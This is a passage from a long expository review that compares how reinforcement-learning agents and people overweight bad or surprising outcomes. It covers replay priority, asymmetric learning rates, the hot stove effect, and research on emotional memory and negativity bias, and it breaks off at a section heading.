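The size of this neglect depends on the units of reward. If a developer divides every reward by 100, the possible loss becomes 1, every error falls within the quadratic part of the Huber loss, and uniform replay learns the exact average. Rescaling rewards can thus take an agent from ignoring a rare disaster to weighting it correctly, even though it would not change an ideal decision-maker's choices.

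### Replaying bad outcomes more often

Priority by surprise treats gains and losses alike. Suppose instead that an agent with a squared-error loss replays each loss $m$ times as often as each gain, with no correction. For a bet that wins $G$ or loses $L$ on a fair coin, its estimate is

$$V = \frac{G - mL}{1+m}$$

If both amounts are 10 and $m$ is 5, the estimate is −40/6, or about −6.7, for a bet that is worth nothing on average. The estimate is positive only when $G$ is more than $m$ times $L$. In economics, a loss-aversion coefficient is the factor by which losses outweigh gains in someone's choices, and $m$ is that factor here. An agent with $m=2$ would refuse a coin toss in which it could win 19 or lose 10.

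A certain loss of 10 hurts a loss-averse person more than a certain gain of 10 pleases them, but an agent that replays losses five times as often still values that loss at −10, because every copy it averages is −10. The multiplier changes the estimate only when an option's outcomes vary. The agent would value a 10% chance of losing 100 at −35.7, but it would value a 10% chance of winning 100 at its true value of 10, because that option has no losses to over-replay. It would therefore overpay for insurance but not for lottery tickets.

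An agent can reach the same estimates with uniform replay if it takes larger steps after bad surprises than after good ones. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form of this rule, with one learning rate for errors that are zero or positive and another for negative errors:

$$V \leftarrow V + \eta_{+}\,\delta \ \text{ if } \delta \ge 0, \qquad V \leftarrow V + \eta_{-}\,\delta \ \text{ if } \delta < 0$$

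On average, the estimate settles where $\eta_+$ times the mean amount by which outcomes exceed it equals $\eta_-$ times the mean amount by which they fall short. Statisticians call this point an expectile, and it is the ordinary mean when the two rates are equal. If $\eta_-$ is five times $\eta_+$, the estimate for the fair bet on ±10 is again −6.7, because a win is 16.7 above it, a loss is 3.3 below it, and 16.7 is five times 3.3.

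Shen and colleagues credit Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) with a convenient way of writing this, which multiplies positive errors by $1-\kappa$ and negative ones by $1+\kappa$, where $\kappa$ lies between −1 and 1. A fair coin toss for a stake of $x$ then has a learned value of $-\kappa x$, so $\kappa$ is the fraction of the stake that the agent subtracts for risk. Replaying each loss five times corresponds to $\kappa = 2/3$. As $\kappa$ approaches 1, the learned value of any gamble approaches its worst outcome.

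Replay counts and learning rates are interchangeable only when the steps are small. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step five times the usual size closes half the gap between the estimate and the outcome. Five ordinary replays in a row close 41% of it, because each starts from a smaller gap than the last.

An outcome can be disappointing without being a loss. In *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain* (Niv, Edlund and colleagues, 2012), people chose between a sure 20 cents and an even chance of 40 cents or nothing. Neither option can lose money, so an agent that over-replays losses would value the gamble correctly at 20 cents. An agent that learns five times as fast from negative errors would value it at 6.7 cents, because getting nothing is worse than it expected.

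This makes choices hard to interpret. The 2026 paper on cognitive models reads a higher rate for negative errors as greater sensitivity to losses or to missing rewards. The same fitted rates could come from a learner that takes equal steps but replays its disappointments. Economists would usually explain cautious choices by curved utility, meaning that 40 cents is less than twice as good to the person as 20. Niv and colleagues explain how this differs from unequal learning rates. Curved utility changes how someone values sure amounts as well as gambles. Unequal rates leave sure amounts alone, because a learner that knows what is coming gets no more errors. (In their comparison, unequal rates explained the choices of 15 of the 16 participants better than curved utility did.)

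A learner could also have both biases at once. One of the functions in Shen and colleagues' example squares the errors and gives negative ones twice the weight of positive ones. Solving for the estimate shows that the agent treats a 10% chance of the better outcome as 19%, an even chance as 41% and a 90% chance as 68%. The agent no longer values the even gamble correctly, but it still overvalues long shots. Shen and colleagues note that this pattern closely resembles the probability weights for gains in prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk.

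### Why an avoided option stays undervalued

A skewed estimate would matter less if experience soon corrected it, but the hot stove effect prevents that correction for options that look bad. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that the effect biases learners against unfamiliar options as well as risky ones.

Occasional exploration helps, but slowly. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers, picking at random on one pull in ten and otherwise pulling the one it values more. It pulls the lower-valued lever on one pull in twenty, so collecting a hundred new payoffs from an undervalued lever takes about 2,000 pulls, compared with about 105 for an overvalued one.

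Denrell and March found that the bias weakens when learners adapt more slowly, adapt less precisely or recall their experience less reliably. Extra replay of bad outcomes should strengthen the bias, because it makes a single bad result weigh more and the learner quicker to give up. They add that the traits that keep a learner from abandoning good options too quickly also make it slow to abandon poor ones.

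In Denrell's later model, the average underestimate is proportional to the standard deviation of the payoffs. If two options have the same average payoff, the more variable one therefore tends to look worse, even without skewed replay.

*Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) proves a stronger result for an agent choosing between two levers. The safe lever always gives a reward of 0, and the risky lever gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent pulls the lever with the higher average reward so far, except for random pulls that become rarer but never stop. Over time, the probability that it pulls the safe lever approaches 1.

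This happens because the agent's choice depends on whether the running total of the risky lever's payoffs is positive or negative. While the total is positive, the agent pulls the lever nearly every time, so the total changes quickly and soon drops below zero. Once it is negative, the agent pulls the lever only on its rare random turns, so the total can stay negative for a very long time. No payoff gets extra weight, and the average payoff approaches its true value because the random pulls never stop. But when the two levers are equally good, even a tiny underestimate of the risky one makes the agent prefer the safe one. If the risky lever pays more on average, this preference is only temporary.

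Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this underestimate affects every option under a wide range of rules that favour whatever has done well so far. For example, suppose two options each pay 1 or 0 with equal probability, and an agent tries each once, then takes a third sample from whichever did better. The expected value of each option's observed average is 0.4375, although both are worth 0.5. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that this result applies to an option chosen in advance and examined at a fixed time. The bias can be positive if someone instead picks the option with the highest average or stops when the results look good. An agent may therefore undervalue its options on the whole and still overvalue the one it currently rates highest.

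Even an ideal learner can give up on an option after one accident. De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, considers a person returning to camp who can either cross some grass that may hide a snake or take a long detour. The person doesn't know how likely a snake is and can find out only by crossing. Under the strategy with the best expected payoff, the person may cross for a while, but will stop only after meeting a snake and will then never cross again. If snakes are rare, the person stops with too high an estimate of the danger. De Lara calls the timing of the switch to the detour a salience bias, but nothing in the model makes the snake more memorable than an uneventful crossing. Giving up after one vivid accident is therefore weak evidence that a learner replays accidents too often.

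A replay buffer can let an agent correct a skewed estimate without new experience, which the simplest learners can't do. In the opening example, the agent that replayed the −5 five times as often as the other payoffs valued the risky lever at 2.14. If it goes back to uniform replay, its ten stored payoffs will bring the estimate back to 5. This fails if the stored payoffs are unrepresentative, because replaying them evenly won't correct an unlucky sample. It also fails once newer experience has pushed them out of the buffer, which will eventually happen if the agent never tries the lever again.

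Skewed replay and avoidance therefore need separate corrections. The importance weights in PER correct for how often the buffer returned a record. One of Haupt and Narayanan's remedies corrects for how likely the agent was to choose the option, by dividing each payoff by the square root of that probability. Another adds a bonus to the estimates of options that the agent has rarely tried. They proved that each can restore risk neutrality under suitable conditions. Experimenters can also limit avoidance, as Niv and colleagues did by including trials with only one option on the screen, so participants kept learning about the gamble even if they would otherwise have avoided it.

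### Over-sampling on purpose

Sometimes a developer wants a cautious agent and gives bad outcomes extra weight on purpose. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, a review, argues that variance is a poor measure of risk for this purpose because it counts unexpectedly good results as much as bad ones. A safety measure should focus on the lower tail, the worst of the possible returns.

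Conditional value at risk does this by averaging only the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst fifth. For the 10% chance of losing 100, half of the worst fifth is the loss and half is zero, so the value is −50. For the risky lever from the opening example, the worst fifth is half −5 and half 5, which averages 0, so a cautious agent would take the sure 5. The agent could learn these values by replaying only the worst fifth of each option's outcomes. For the first gamble, replaying the loss nine times as often would also give −50. Importance weights that restored the ordinary average would remove this caution.

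In this case, −50 is the correct conditional value at risk, although it would be a mistake for another part of the system to use it as the expected reward. Conditional value at risk can never be higher than the average, whereas PER, by prioritizing surprise, can accidentally raise the value of a lottery ticket from 10 to 16.6. A developer who relied on uncorrected PER for caution could get an agent that is careful about rare disasters but takes reckless gambles on rare jackpots.

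Methods that set risk attitudes deliberately can also come with guarantees. *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods* (Kose and Ruszczynski, 2020) develops versions of TD learning for a chosen measure of risk and proves that they converge. With PER, an agent's final risk attitude may depend on when training stops.

In tasks with several steps, caution accumulates because pessimism about later steps spreads back to earlier ones. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) describes this effect in an agent that lowers its learning targets when the next return is uncertain. The paper tests it on a navigation task in which the best route on average goes straight to the goal, but a risk-averse agent should go around a danger zone. Agents trained with stronger pessimism tended to go around. Each setting had only one training run, so the result illustrates the effect but doesn't measure how reliable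 it is.

Accidental skew would accumulate in the same way. Suppose a route has three separate hazards, each with a 10% chance of losing 100, and the agent does not discount later losses. The average loss on the route is 30, but with $k=2.36$ its learned value would be −49.7, so the agent would take a detour that loses 40 instead.

Over-sampling can be useful even to someone who only wants the average. A person who imagines five random outcomes of the 10% gamble has a 59% chance of never imagining the loss. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* therefore argues that people with limited time should simulate the most important outcomes more often than their probability warrants. Its model, utility-weighted sampling, favours outcomes with extreme utilities, whether good or bad, and can explain why people overestimate how often extreme events happen. To estimate the average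 accurately, people would still have to correct for the extra draws, as an agent does with importance weights.

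## How emotion and surprise strengthen human memory

Researchers infer which experiences gain priority in human memory from what people later remember and from brain recordings. Rouhani and colleagues argue that emotional events gain priority through an affect route, which depends mainly on arousal, and a prediction route, which depends on prediction errors.

### From stress hormones to lasting memories

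The usual explanation of how emotion strengthens memory comes mostly from the neuroscientist James McGaugh, who worked mainly with rats. A new memory is fragile until it stabilizes through a process called consolidation. McGaugh proposed that hormones released by an emotional experience act during consolidation to make the memory last.

When something frightening or exciting happens, the adrenal glands release adrenaline into the blood. Adrenaline cannot enter the brain, but it activates receptors on the vagus nerve, which carries the signal to the brainstem. Cells there send noradrenaline to the basolateral amygdala, the part of the amygdala most involved in emotional memory. The locus coeruleus, the brain's main source of noradrenaline, also releases it directly into the amygdala. The amygdala then strengthens memory consolidation in the hippocampus and other areas. Glucocorticoids, slower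 stress hormones such as cortisol, amplify the effect.

Timing is important evidence for this account. *Glucocorticoid-induced enhancement of extinction* reviews experiments in which glucocorticoids improved long-term memory even when researchers gave them shortly after training, so the hormones could not have worked by making the learner pay more attention during training. Other experiments show that the amygdala is necessary for the memory improvement. *The neuroenergetics of stress hormones in the hippocampus and implications for memory* reports that noradrenaline does not improve memory in animals with damage to the basolateral amygdala, and that stress does not improve it when a drug blocks the amygdala's noradrenaline receptors.

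The effects of drugs that act on the whole body are harder to interpret, because adrenaline also makes the liver release glucose, which can itself improve memory. *Making Memories Matter* points out that beta-blockers, which block the receptors for adrenaline and noradrenaline, probably interfere with this process too. So if a beta-blocker weakens an emotional memory, the cause may lie partly outside the brain.

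*Stress-Induced Increase in Cortisol Negatively Affects the Consolidation of Contextual Elements* describes how stress before or during learning helps people remember emotional material but impairs their memory for neutral material. Prioritized replay has a similar trade-off, because raising one transition's priority lowers the chance of sampling all the others.

Arousal can also preserve detail. Memories normally become vaguer over the weeks, but Rouhani and colleagues describe rats that received noradrenaline after learning and could still tell a threatening place from very similar ones 28 days later. However, arousal may preserve only some details. Someone facing a gun tends to remember the gun and little else, and upsetting pictures often strengthen memory for the picture while weakening memory for what went with it. This could limit the effect on later choices, because a person who vividly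 remembers a loss but not which option led to it has no reason to think worse of that option. Pursuing rewards seems to have the opposite effect. It engages dopamine, another chemical messenger, and tends to bind an event to its surroundings.

Emotion can strengthen memories of good events as well as bad ones. *The Influences of Emotion on Learning and Memory* reports that amygdala activity while people take in pleasant or unpleasant material correlates with how well they recall it later. Arousal alone therefore gives no reason to expect memory to favour bad events. That bias would require something more, such as bad events being more arousing on average or being remembered better at the same level of arousal.

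### Recording the brain during emotional memories

*Awake ripples enhance emotional memory encoding in the human brain* (Zhang, Skelin and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from the amygdala and hippocampus of seven people with epilepsy, who had electrodes implanted to locate their seizures. The patients looked at 148 images for two seconds each and rated each one as negative, neutral or positive. In a later test, they had to pick out new images, some of which were slightly altered versions of earlier ones. They correctly identified 93.9% of the completely new images as new, but only 61.5% of the altered ones. They spotted alterations better when the original image was more arousing, but whether it was pleasant or unpleasant made no reliable difference.

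The researchers studied ripples, very brief bursts of fast, synchronized activity in the hippocampus. In rodents, memories tend to reactivate during ripples. Six of the patients had enough ripples to analyse. In the short interval between an image disappearing and the patient rating it, ripples were more frequent if the image was arousing, and also if the patient would later tell it from its altered version. The ripple rate while the image was on the screen predicted neither.

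During these ripples, brain activity resembled the activity recorded while the patient viewed the image. For images that patients later distinguished correctly, the resemblance appeared in the amygdala about a tenth of a second before it appeared in the hippocampus. Amygdala activity also predicted hippocampal activity better than the reverse. This fits McGaugh's account, in which the amygdala influences the hippocampus.

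Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the patients may have been holding each image in mind to rate it, in which case the resemblance would reflect working memory instead of the replay of a stored memory. The study also had only six patients. With a sample that small, their test of ripple rates gives a p-value of about 0.03 even when every patient shows the same difference, so it could not have provided strong evidence.

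In *Memory Boost for Recurring Emotional Events Is Driven by Initial Amygdala Response*, Krenz, Alink and colleagues (2025) showed 103 healthy young adults the same 30 negative and 30 neutral scenes three times while scanning their brains. Immediately afterwards, the participants recalled 60.7% of the negative scenes and 43.6% of the neutral ones.

During the first viewing, activity in the left amygdala and the front of the right hippocampus was more closely tied to later recall for negative scenes than for neutral ones. By the third viewing this difference had disappeared. The negative scenes that people later recalled also produced more consistent patterns of activity across the three viewings in several areas of the cortex. In one of these areas, the superior parietal lobule, consistency explained more of the recall advantage for negative scenes when the amygdala had responded strongly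 at first. By the study's estimates, however, this consistency accounted for only about 6% of the effect of emotion on recall.

These results suggest that an emotional event may gain its priority at the first encounter and keep it as the amygdala's response fades. In PER, by contrast, a transition loses priority as the agent learns to predict it. The experiment included no pleasant scenes, so the results may not apply to pleasant events. People also recalled the scenes straight away, before much consolidation could happen. Krenz and colleagues note that earlier researchers attributed this kind of immediate advantage to extra attention.

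### Stimulating the amygdala without causing emotion

Recordings cannot show whether the amygdala causes better memory or merely responds to the same events. *Direct electrical stimulation of the amygdala enhances declarative memory in humans* (Inman, Manns and colleagues, 2018) tested this in 14 people with epilepsy. The patients looked at 160 pictures of ordinary objects. The researchers stimulated the amygdala with a weak current for one second after each picture in a randomly chosen half. They tested memory for some of the pictures immediately and for others the next day.

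The memory measure, $d'$, is 0 for someone who is guessing and rises as people get better at telling old pictures from new ones. The next day, the average was 1.60 for pictures followed by stimulation and 1.37 for the rest. For someone with no bias towards answering "old" or "new", that would mean about 79% correct instead of 75%. In the immediate test, the scores were 2.68 and 2.55, not a reliable difference. A benefit that appears only after a day fits the idea that the amygdala acts on consolidation, though the immediate scores may have been too high to show one.

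None of the patients could feel the stimulation or reported any emotion from it, which rules out the possibility that the current frightened them into dwelling on the picture. Pictures shown a few seconds after a stimulated one did not benefit, as they would have if the effect came from a slow rise in blood hormones. The current came in a rhythm called theta burst, which can produce long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of the connections between neurons. *Human single-neuron activity is modulated by intracranial theta burst stimulation* suggests this kind of process as the likely explanation.

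In a later study by several of the same researchers, *Direct electrical stimulation of the human amygdala enhances recognition memory for objects* (Wahlstrom, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), eight patients completed 14 sessions in total with pictures of objects and outdoor scenes. Stimulation raised the next-day $d'$ for objects by 0.23, the same gain as in 2018, while the average change for scenes was −0.04. Wahlstrom and colleagues conclude that the amygdala favours some kinds of content over others. They also found that single pulses to the amygdala produced larger responses in the front of the hippocampus, which is important for remembering objects, than in the back, which is more involved in remembering places.

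The evidence that stimulation helps patients remember objects is stronger than the evidence that it affects memory for objects and scenes differently. A standard test for that difference gave a p-value of 0.21, and the difference was significant only when the researchers compared the gains from each session directly. The patients also remembered scenes less well to begin with, which may have made any improvement harder to detect.

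Neither study tested whether stimulation changed what the patients preferred. In 11 of the 14 sessions in the later study, patients said whether they liked each picture as they studied it, but the next day they said only whether they recognized it and how sure they were.

### Surprise as a separate route

Stressful events are usually surprising as well, so surprise might explain some of the memory advantage that people attribute to stress. Rouhani and colleagues describe a study that separated the two by giving people information beforehand that made a stressful event less surprising. Participants' bodies reacted to the stress as strongly as usual, but most of the memory advantage disappeared. Because arousal stayed the same while memory changed, this is good evidence that prediction affects memory through a route separate from arousal.

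Surprises can improve memory even when they are pleasant. Rouhani and colleagues review experiments in which people saw a series of pictures and predicted whether each would lead to an electric shock. People remembered a picture better when an unexpected shock followed it or when an expected shock did not come. In a follow-up experiment, the unexpected absence of a shock was especially memorable.

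Rouhani and Niv used money instead of shocks and recruited people online. In their first experiment, 81 people learned the resale value of objects. On each trial, they saw an object, estimated the average value of such objects, and then saw the payoff together with a second object. In the second experiment, 685 people did the same with indoor and outdoor scenes, where one category was worth more on average. Just over half were not told to remember the scenes.

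In every version, people remembered the second picture better when the payoff was further from their estimate, whether it was higher or lower. The size of the payoff itself did not predict memory.

The direction of the error did matter when the first picture appeared. Suppose someone has learned that outdoor scenes pay 60 cents on average and indoor scenes pay 40. An outdoor scene is then better than expected, so it produces a positive prediction error before any money arrives. People remembered the first picture better when it came from the more valuable category. Their memory therefore favoured promising cues as well as surprising outcomes, whereas PER ignores the sign of the error at every step. Rouhani and Niv link the effect of promising cues to dopamine and the effect of surprising payoffs to noradrenaline, but they did not measure brain activity.

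A large surprise may also separate people's memories of what came before it from their memories of what came after. Rouhani and colleagues report that when a surprise signals a lasting change, people remember the surprising event better but become worse at remembering the order of events on either side of it. Large surprises don't divide memory this way in an environment that is always unpredictable, such as a casino. A person who thinks a loss on a gamble means the odds have changed may disregard earlier payoffs instead of averaging the loss with them. Their estimate of the gamble's value would then fall sharply, even if they never replayed the loss.

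### Do good and bad surprises have different effects?

Some experiments seem to show that good surprises improve memory more than bad ones. Several use a vocabulary task that De Loof and colleagues introduced in 2018. Participants see an English word and four Swahili words. The computer frames one, two or all four of these, and participants guess which framed word is the translation. They then see the correct answer and receive money if they guessed right. A correct guess from four options is more surprising than a correct guess from two, and with only one option there is no surprise. De Loof and colleagues found that memory for the translations improved steadily as the signed prediction error rose.

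In *Does signed prediction error drive declarative memory?*, Gurunandan, Greve and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with 60 people who were paid for correct guesses and 54 who were not. The overall pattern was similar, though the size of the prediction error predicted memory slightly better than its signed value. But participants often said they had looked for similarities between the languages, which suggested an explanation that did not involve prediction errors.

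Suppose a participant has a hunch about one of the four Swahili words before the frames appear. That word has a 25% chance of getting a frame when there is one frame, 50% when there are two and 100% when there are four. If the participant later forgets the correct answer and falls back on the hunch, the hunch will be right in 25%, 50% or 100% of the trials where the original guess was correct, and in none of the trials where the original guess was wrong. Test scores will therefore rise with the size of the good surprise, even if surprise has no effect on memory.

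In a final experiment, 60 people could choose any of the four words and rated their confidence in each guess. The computer declared half the guesses correct at random. The competing explanations now made different predictions:

| What determines the test score | Best scores expected after | Worst scores expected after |
|---|---|---|
| Signed prediction error | unexpected successes | confident mistakes |
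| Unsigned prediction error | unexpected successes and confident mistakes | confident successes and unconfident mistakes |
| Falling back on a hunch | confident successes | confident mistakes |

The results matched the pattern in the last row. A model with separate memories of the correct answer and the hunch fitted the scores much better than a model based on either kind of prediction error. Adding an effect of unsigned error to the two-memory model did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra complexity.

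This seriously weakens the case that signed errors help people remember newly learned pairs, because Gurunandan and colleagues know of no evidence for that effect outside the vocabulary task. They are more cautious about unsigned errors. Some of them had earlier found that people remembered unexpected pairs better, in experiments where old guesses had little chance to interfere. The same explanation is harder to apply to Rouhani and Niv's results, because their participants only had to say whether they had seen a picture before and had no earlier guess about the answer to rely on.

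Tests of picture recognition have not settled whether surprise strengthens memory. In *The effect of prediction error on episodic memory encoding*, Pupillo, Ortiz-Tudela and colleagues (2023) taught people which kinds of objects tended to appear after particular scenes. One experiment had 32 participants and another had 40, and neither offered money for correct predictions. People remembered more surprising objects better when they had predicted the kind of object correctly, but worse when they had predicted it incorrectly.

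The final vocabulary experiment is consistent with this for mistakes, since people did worst after confident ones, but not for successes, since people did better when they had expected to be right. The findings may be mixed because being right or wrong affects memory separately from surprise. Rouhani and Niv's participants received the same payoff whatever they estimated, so a large error was not a failure in the way a wrong vocabulary answer was. But no experiment has yet compared all these conditions directly.

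### What people remembered and what they chose

At the end of their experiments, Rouhani and Niv also asked people to choose between the two pictures from a single trial. Both pictures had the same payoff, so there was no financial reason to prefer either. People tended to choose the picture that had appeared with the payoff if the payoff had been better than expected, and the picture that had come before it if the payoff had been disappointing.

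This preference depended on the sign of the payoff error, even after the analysis accounted for the error's size. Memory for the pictures depended on the size of the error but not its sign, so better memory is unlikely to explain the preference. Rouhani and Niv suggest that the good or bad feeling from the payoff may have transferred to the picture. The test also provides little evidence about risk attitudes, because nobody had to choose between a sure payoff and a gamble.

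Surprise affected what people learned as well as what they remembered. When the error was larger, people corrected their estimates by a larger fraction of it. This resembles minimizing a loss that raises the error to a power above 2. People who learned about a lopsided gamble this way would give its rare outcome too much weight, even without replaying it. The experiment with scenes could not reveal such a bias, because its payoffs were spread evenly around each average, so the effects of high and low payoffs would have cancelled out.

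Learning and memory can change in opposite directions. In another experiment that Rouhani and colleagues review, people remembered pictures better when payoffs were highly variable than when they were steadier, but they adjusted their estimates by a smaller fraction of each error. Smaller adjustments are sensible when payoffs are noisy, because a single result is weak evidence about the average. A gambler could therefore vividly remember the biggest wins and losses and still estimate the average payoff fairly accurately. But those memories could distort the next bet if the gambler relied on them instead of that estimate.

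## Whether bad outcomes weigh more than good ones

In the memory experiments so far, surprise and arousal mattered more than whether an event was good or bad. But according to an influential thesis in psychology, bad events have stronger effects than good ones in almost every area of life. If that is right, people who keep recalling emotional experiences should become pessimistic about any option that sometimes goes wrong.

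### The negativity-bias thesis

In *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) reviewed research on topics from close relationships to learning. They concluded that bad events have larger or longer-lasting effects than good events of the same type, though many good events can outweigh a single bad one. Their evolutionary explanation is that an animal usually survives missing an opportunity but may die if it ignores a danger even once.

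Baumeister and colleagues cite a study in which lottery winners were no happier than other people about a year after winning, while people paralysed by accidents were still less happy. They admit that nobody can show these events to be equally large, and they put more trust in diary studies, which cover everything that happens in a day. In one of these, people felt worse the day after a bad day, but no better the day after a good one.

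In the same year, Rozin and Royzman, in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, divided negativity bias into four parts:

- **Potency:** losing $100 feels worse than winning $100 feels good.
- **Steeper gradients:** a bad event grows more unpleasant as it approaches faster than a good event grows more pleasant.
- **Dominance:** a mixture is worse than the sum of its parts. Suppose losing $100 feels exactly as bad as winning $150 feels good. If both happen together and the result still feels bad, that is dominance.
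- **Differentiation:** people have a richer vocabulary for bad things than for good ones.

Rozin and Royzman also accept that plenty of evidence supports positive biases. They credit earlier researchers with a way to reconcile these with negative biases. Bad events are rarer than good ones but more urgent, so it makes sense to expect good outcomes while watching for bad ones. A person could therefore make optimistic estimates and still react strongly to threats.

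Baumeister's side still holds that bad is stronger than good. In a later BPS interview, *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, one of the reviewers said they had searched hard for cases where good was stronger, all else being equal, and had found none.

Bad events could weigh more than good ones for a learner in several ways. They might attract more attention, leave stronger memories, change estimates more, or count for more in the final choice. Any of these could be true without the others.

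### Attention and memory

Some evidence suggests that people react more strongly to bad things from the start. Baumeister and colleagues describe an experiment in which people smelled various odours while alone, and raters later watched videos of their faces. The raters identified unpleasant odours most accurately, partly because those odours produced more facial movement. However, a stronger reaction does not necessarily lead to a stronger memory.

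The earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Rouhani and Niv showed no general memory advantage for bad events. Emotion also tends to fade faster from unpleasant memories than from pleasant ones, so someone who often recalls an old loss may feel less and less of the original distress.

### Learning more from good surprises

The claim that bad events teach more than good ones has met the most direct opposition. In *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017) asked people to choose repeatedly between pairs of abstract symbols. Each symbol had a fixed 25% or 75% chance of paying €0.50, and people had to learn these chances by trial and error. When a symbol didn't pay, the 50 people in the first experiment got nothing, while the 35 in the second lost €0.50.

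The researchers fitted two models to the choices. One used a single learning rate, and the other had separate rates for outcomes that were better and worse than expected. The model with separate rates fitted better in both experiments:

| Worse outcome | Rate after good surprises | Rate after bad surprises | Learned value of an even chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.36 | 0.22 | as if 62% |
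| losing €0.50 | 0.45 | 0.18 | as if 71% |

The last column is calculated from the average rates, using the balance between good and bad surprises explained earlier. A learner with these average rates would overvalue gambles, the opposite of what a negativity bias predicts. Participants also varied widely around the averages. In the first experiment, the single-rate model fit half of them better. The other half had an average rate of only 0.04 after bad surprises, so they hardly learned from them.

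These people might have been responding to good news in general or to news that they had chosen well. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, separated the two by also showing people what they would have received from the symbol they rejected. People who favour good news in general should learn more from good surprises about both symbols, whereas people who favour confirmation should learn more from bad surprises about the rejected symbol, because those suggest that they were right to reject it.

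The results supported a confirmation bias. The 20 people in this experiment learned more from good surprises about the symbol they chose and from bad surprises about the one they rejected. A model with separate learning rates for confirming and disconfirming outcomes fitted better than a model with separate rates for good and bad surprises. For one pair of symbols, the odds switched halfway through, and people with a stronger bias did worse after the switch.

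The confirmation bias seems to depend on having a choice. *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* reports four experiments in which people sometimes chose freely and sometimes had to take the option they were given. The bias appeared only for free choices, whether rewards were common or rare. A review by Palminteri and Lebreton, *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, reports a similar imbalance in learning rates across settings and species.

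Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *Neurocognitive biases from the lab to real life* (Vandendriessche and Palminteri, 2023) discusses a study of university students' expectations about their grades. The students were more likely to update their expectations when a grade was better than expected than when it was worse.

A confirmation bias can improve choices even when it makes value estimates less accurate. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* gives the example of two options with reward probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the bias raises the estimate for the better option to 0.7, the gap between the two estimates widens, and a person who sometimes chooses carelessly will pick the better option more often.

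### Repeating a choice out of habit

Habit could also explain these results. Someone who ignores disappointing outcomes will tend to repeat earlier choices, but so will someone who learns equally from good and bad outcomes and has formed a habit. Researchers who fit a model with no term for habit may therefore mistake habit for biased learning.

Researchers usually try to separate habit from biased learning by adding a habit term to the model. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, showed that this isn't enough. They simulated people who repeated choices out of habit but learned equally from good and bad surprises, then fitted the simulated choices with a model that allowed for both habit and biased learning. The fits still showed a bias that wasn't there. In one common design, the false bias disappeared only after about 7,000 trials, while the experiments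 they examined usually had between 200 and 400.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues then tested whether the bias in real data was larger than habit alone would produce. It was larger in five of ten published experiments when measured as the difference between the two learning rates, and in four when that difference was divided by the sum of the rates. The first experiment by Lefebvre and colleagues and the second by Palminteri and colleagues showed a larger bias on both measures. The bias also remained in the pooled data from all ten experiments, with a difference in learning rates of around 0.1.

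There is still good evidence for a confirmation bias, but a smaller one than the original estimates suggested. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, likewise cite a recent meta-analysis that found both biased learning and habit in people's choices.

### Differences with age and between individuals

In other experiments, people learn more from bad surprises than from good ones. Rosenbaum, Grassie and Hartley (2022), in *Valence biases in reinforcement learning shift across adolescence and modulate subsequent memory*, tested 62 people aged 8 to 27. The participants learned about five "point machines", some with fixed payouts and others with uncertain ones. For example, one machine always paid 20 points, and another paid either 0 or 40 with equal probability. When two machines had the same average payout, no learning bias earned more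 points, so any consistent preference would reflect the participants' own leanings.

Rosenbaum and colleagues found that people chose a gamble over a sure payoff with the same average only 37% of the time. Adolescents chose it less often than children or adults. The fitted learning rate for bad surprises rose until about age 18 and then fell, while the rate for good surprises showed no reliable change with age. The researchers had expected the opposite, because adolescents are known for taking risks. The adolescents did report taking more risks in daily life, but people's reports did not reliably predict their choices in the task.

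Each payoff appeared with a picture of an object, and the participants later took an unannounced memory test. They remembered pictures better when the payoff had been more surprising. People who learned more from bad surprises better remembered the pictures shown with bad surprises, and the reverse was true of people who learned more from good surprises.

Rosenbaum and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed data from 305 adults in an earlier experiment by Rouhani and others. People differed mainly in how well they remembered bad surprises, since everyone tended to remember large good surprises well. The original analysis had averaged over people with opposite biases, so it found that only the size of the surprise mattered.

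This is some of the best evidence so far that memory and preference can be biased in the same direction, but it doesn't show which causes which. People who learn more from a bad payoff may also store it more strongly. Or people who remember bad payoffs more easily may draw on those memories when they choose, and so avoid the gamble. Selective memory would be causing the risk attitude only in the second case. Rosenbaum and colleagues note that they can't distinguish the two cases with their design.

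It is also unclear why these participants tended to learn more from bad surprises when Lefebvre and colleagues' participants tended to learn more from good ones. The 305 adults may have learned slightly more from bad surprises on average because they only predicted payoffs and never chose between options, which would fit the finding that the confirmation bias needs a free choice. But the people using the point machines chose freely on many trials and still tended to learn more from bad surprises.

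Habit may partly explain what looks like a stronger response to bad surprises. In simulations by Vidal-Perez and colleagues, simulated people who learned equally from good and bad surprises but tended to repeat their choices came to prefer a sure payoff to an equally good gamble. Even those with a confirmation bias of realistic size preferred the sure payoff. The hot stove effect probably contributes. The four main models that Rosenbaum and colleagues compared had no term for habit, so a habit of choosing the safe machine might have looked like a stronger response to bad surprises. A model with curved utility and a single learning rate fitted the choices about equally well.

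A person's leaning toward optimism or pessimism may change with experience as well as age. Fisher, Whyte and Hohwy (2025), in *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias*, cite evidence that people with depression either lack the usual optimism or overestimate the chance of bad outcomes. They also simulated how a child might lose an optimistic bias through repeated exposure to negative, high-arousal events. The simulation shows that this can happen in their model, but they did not test it on real children.

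### Avoiding punishment when there is none

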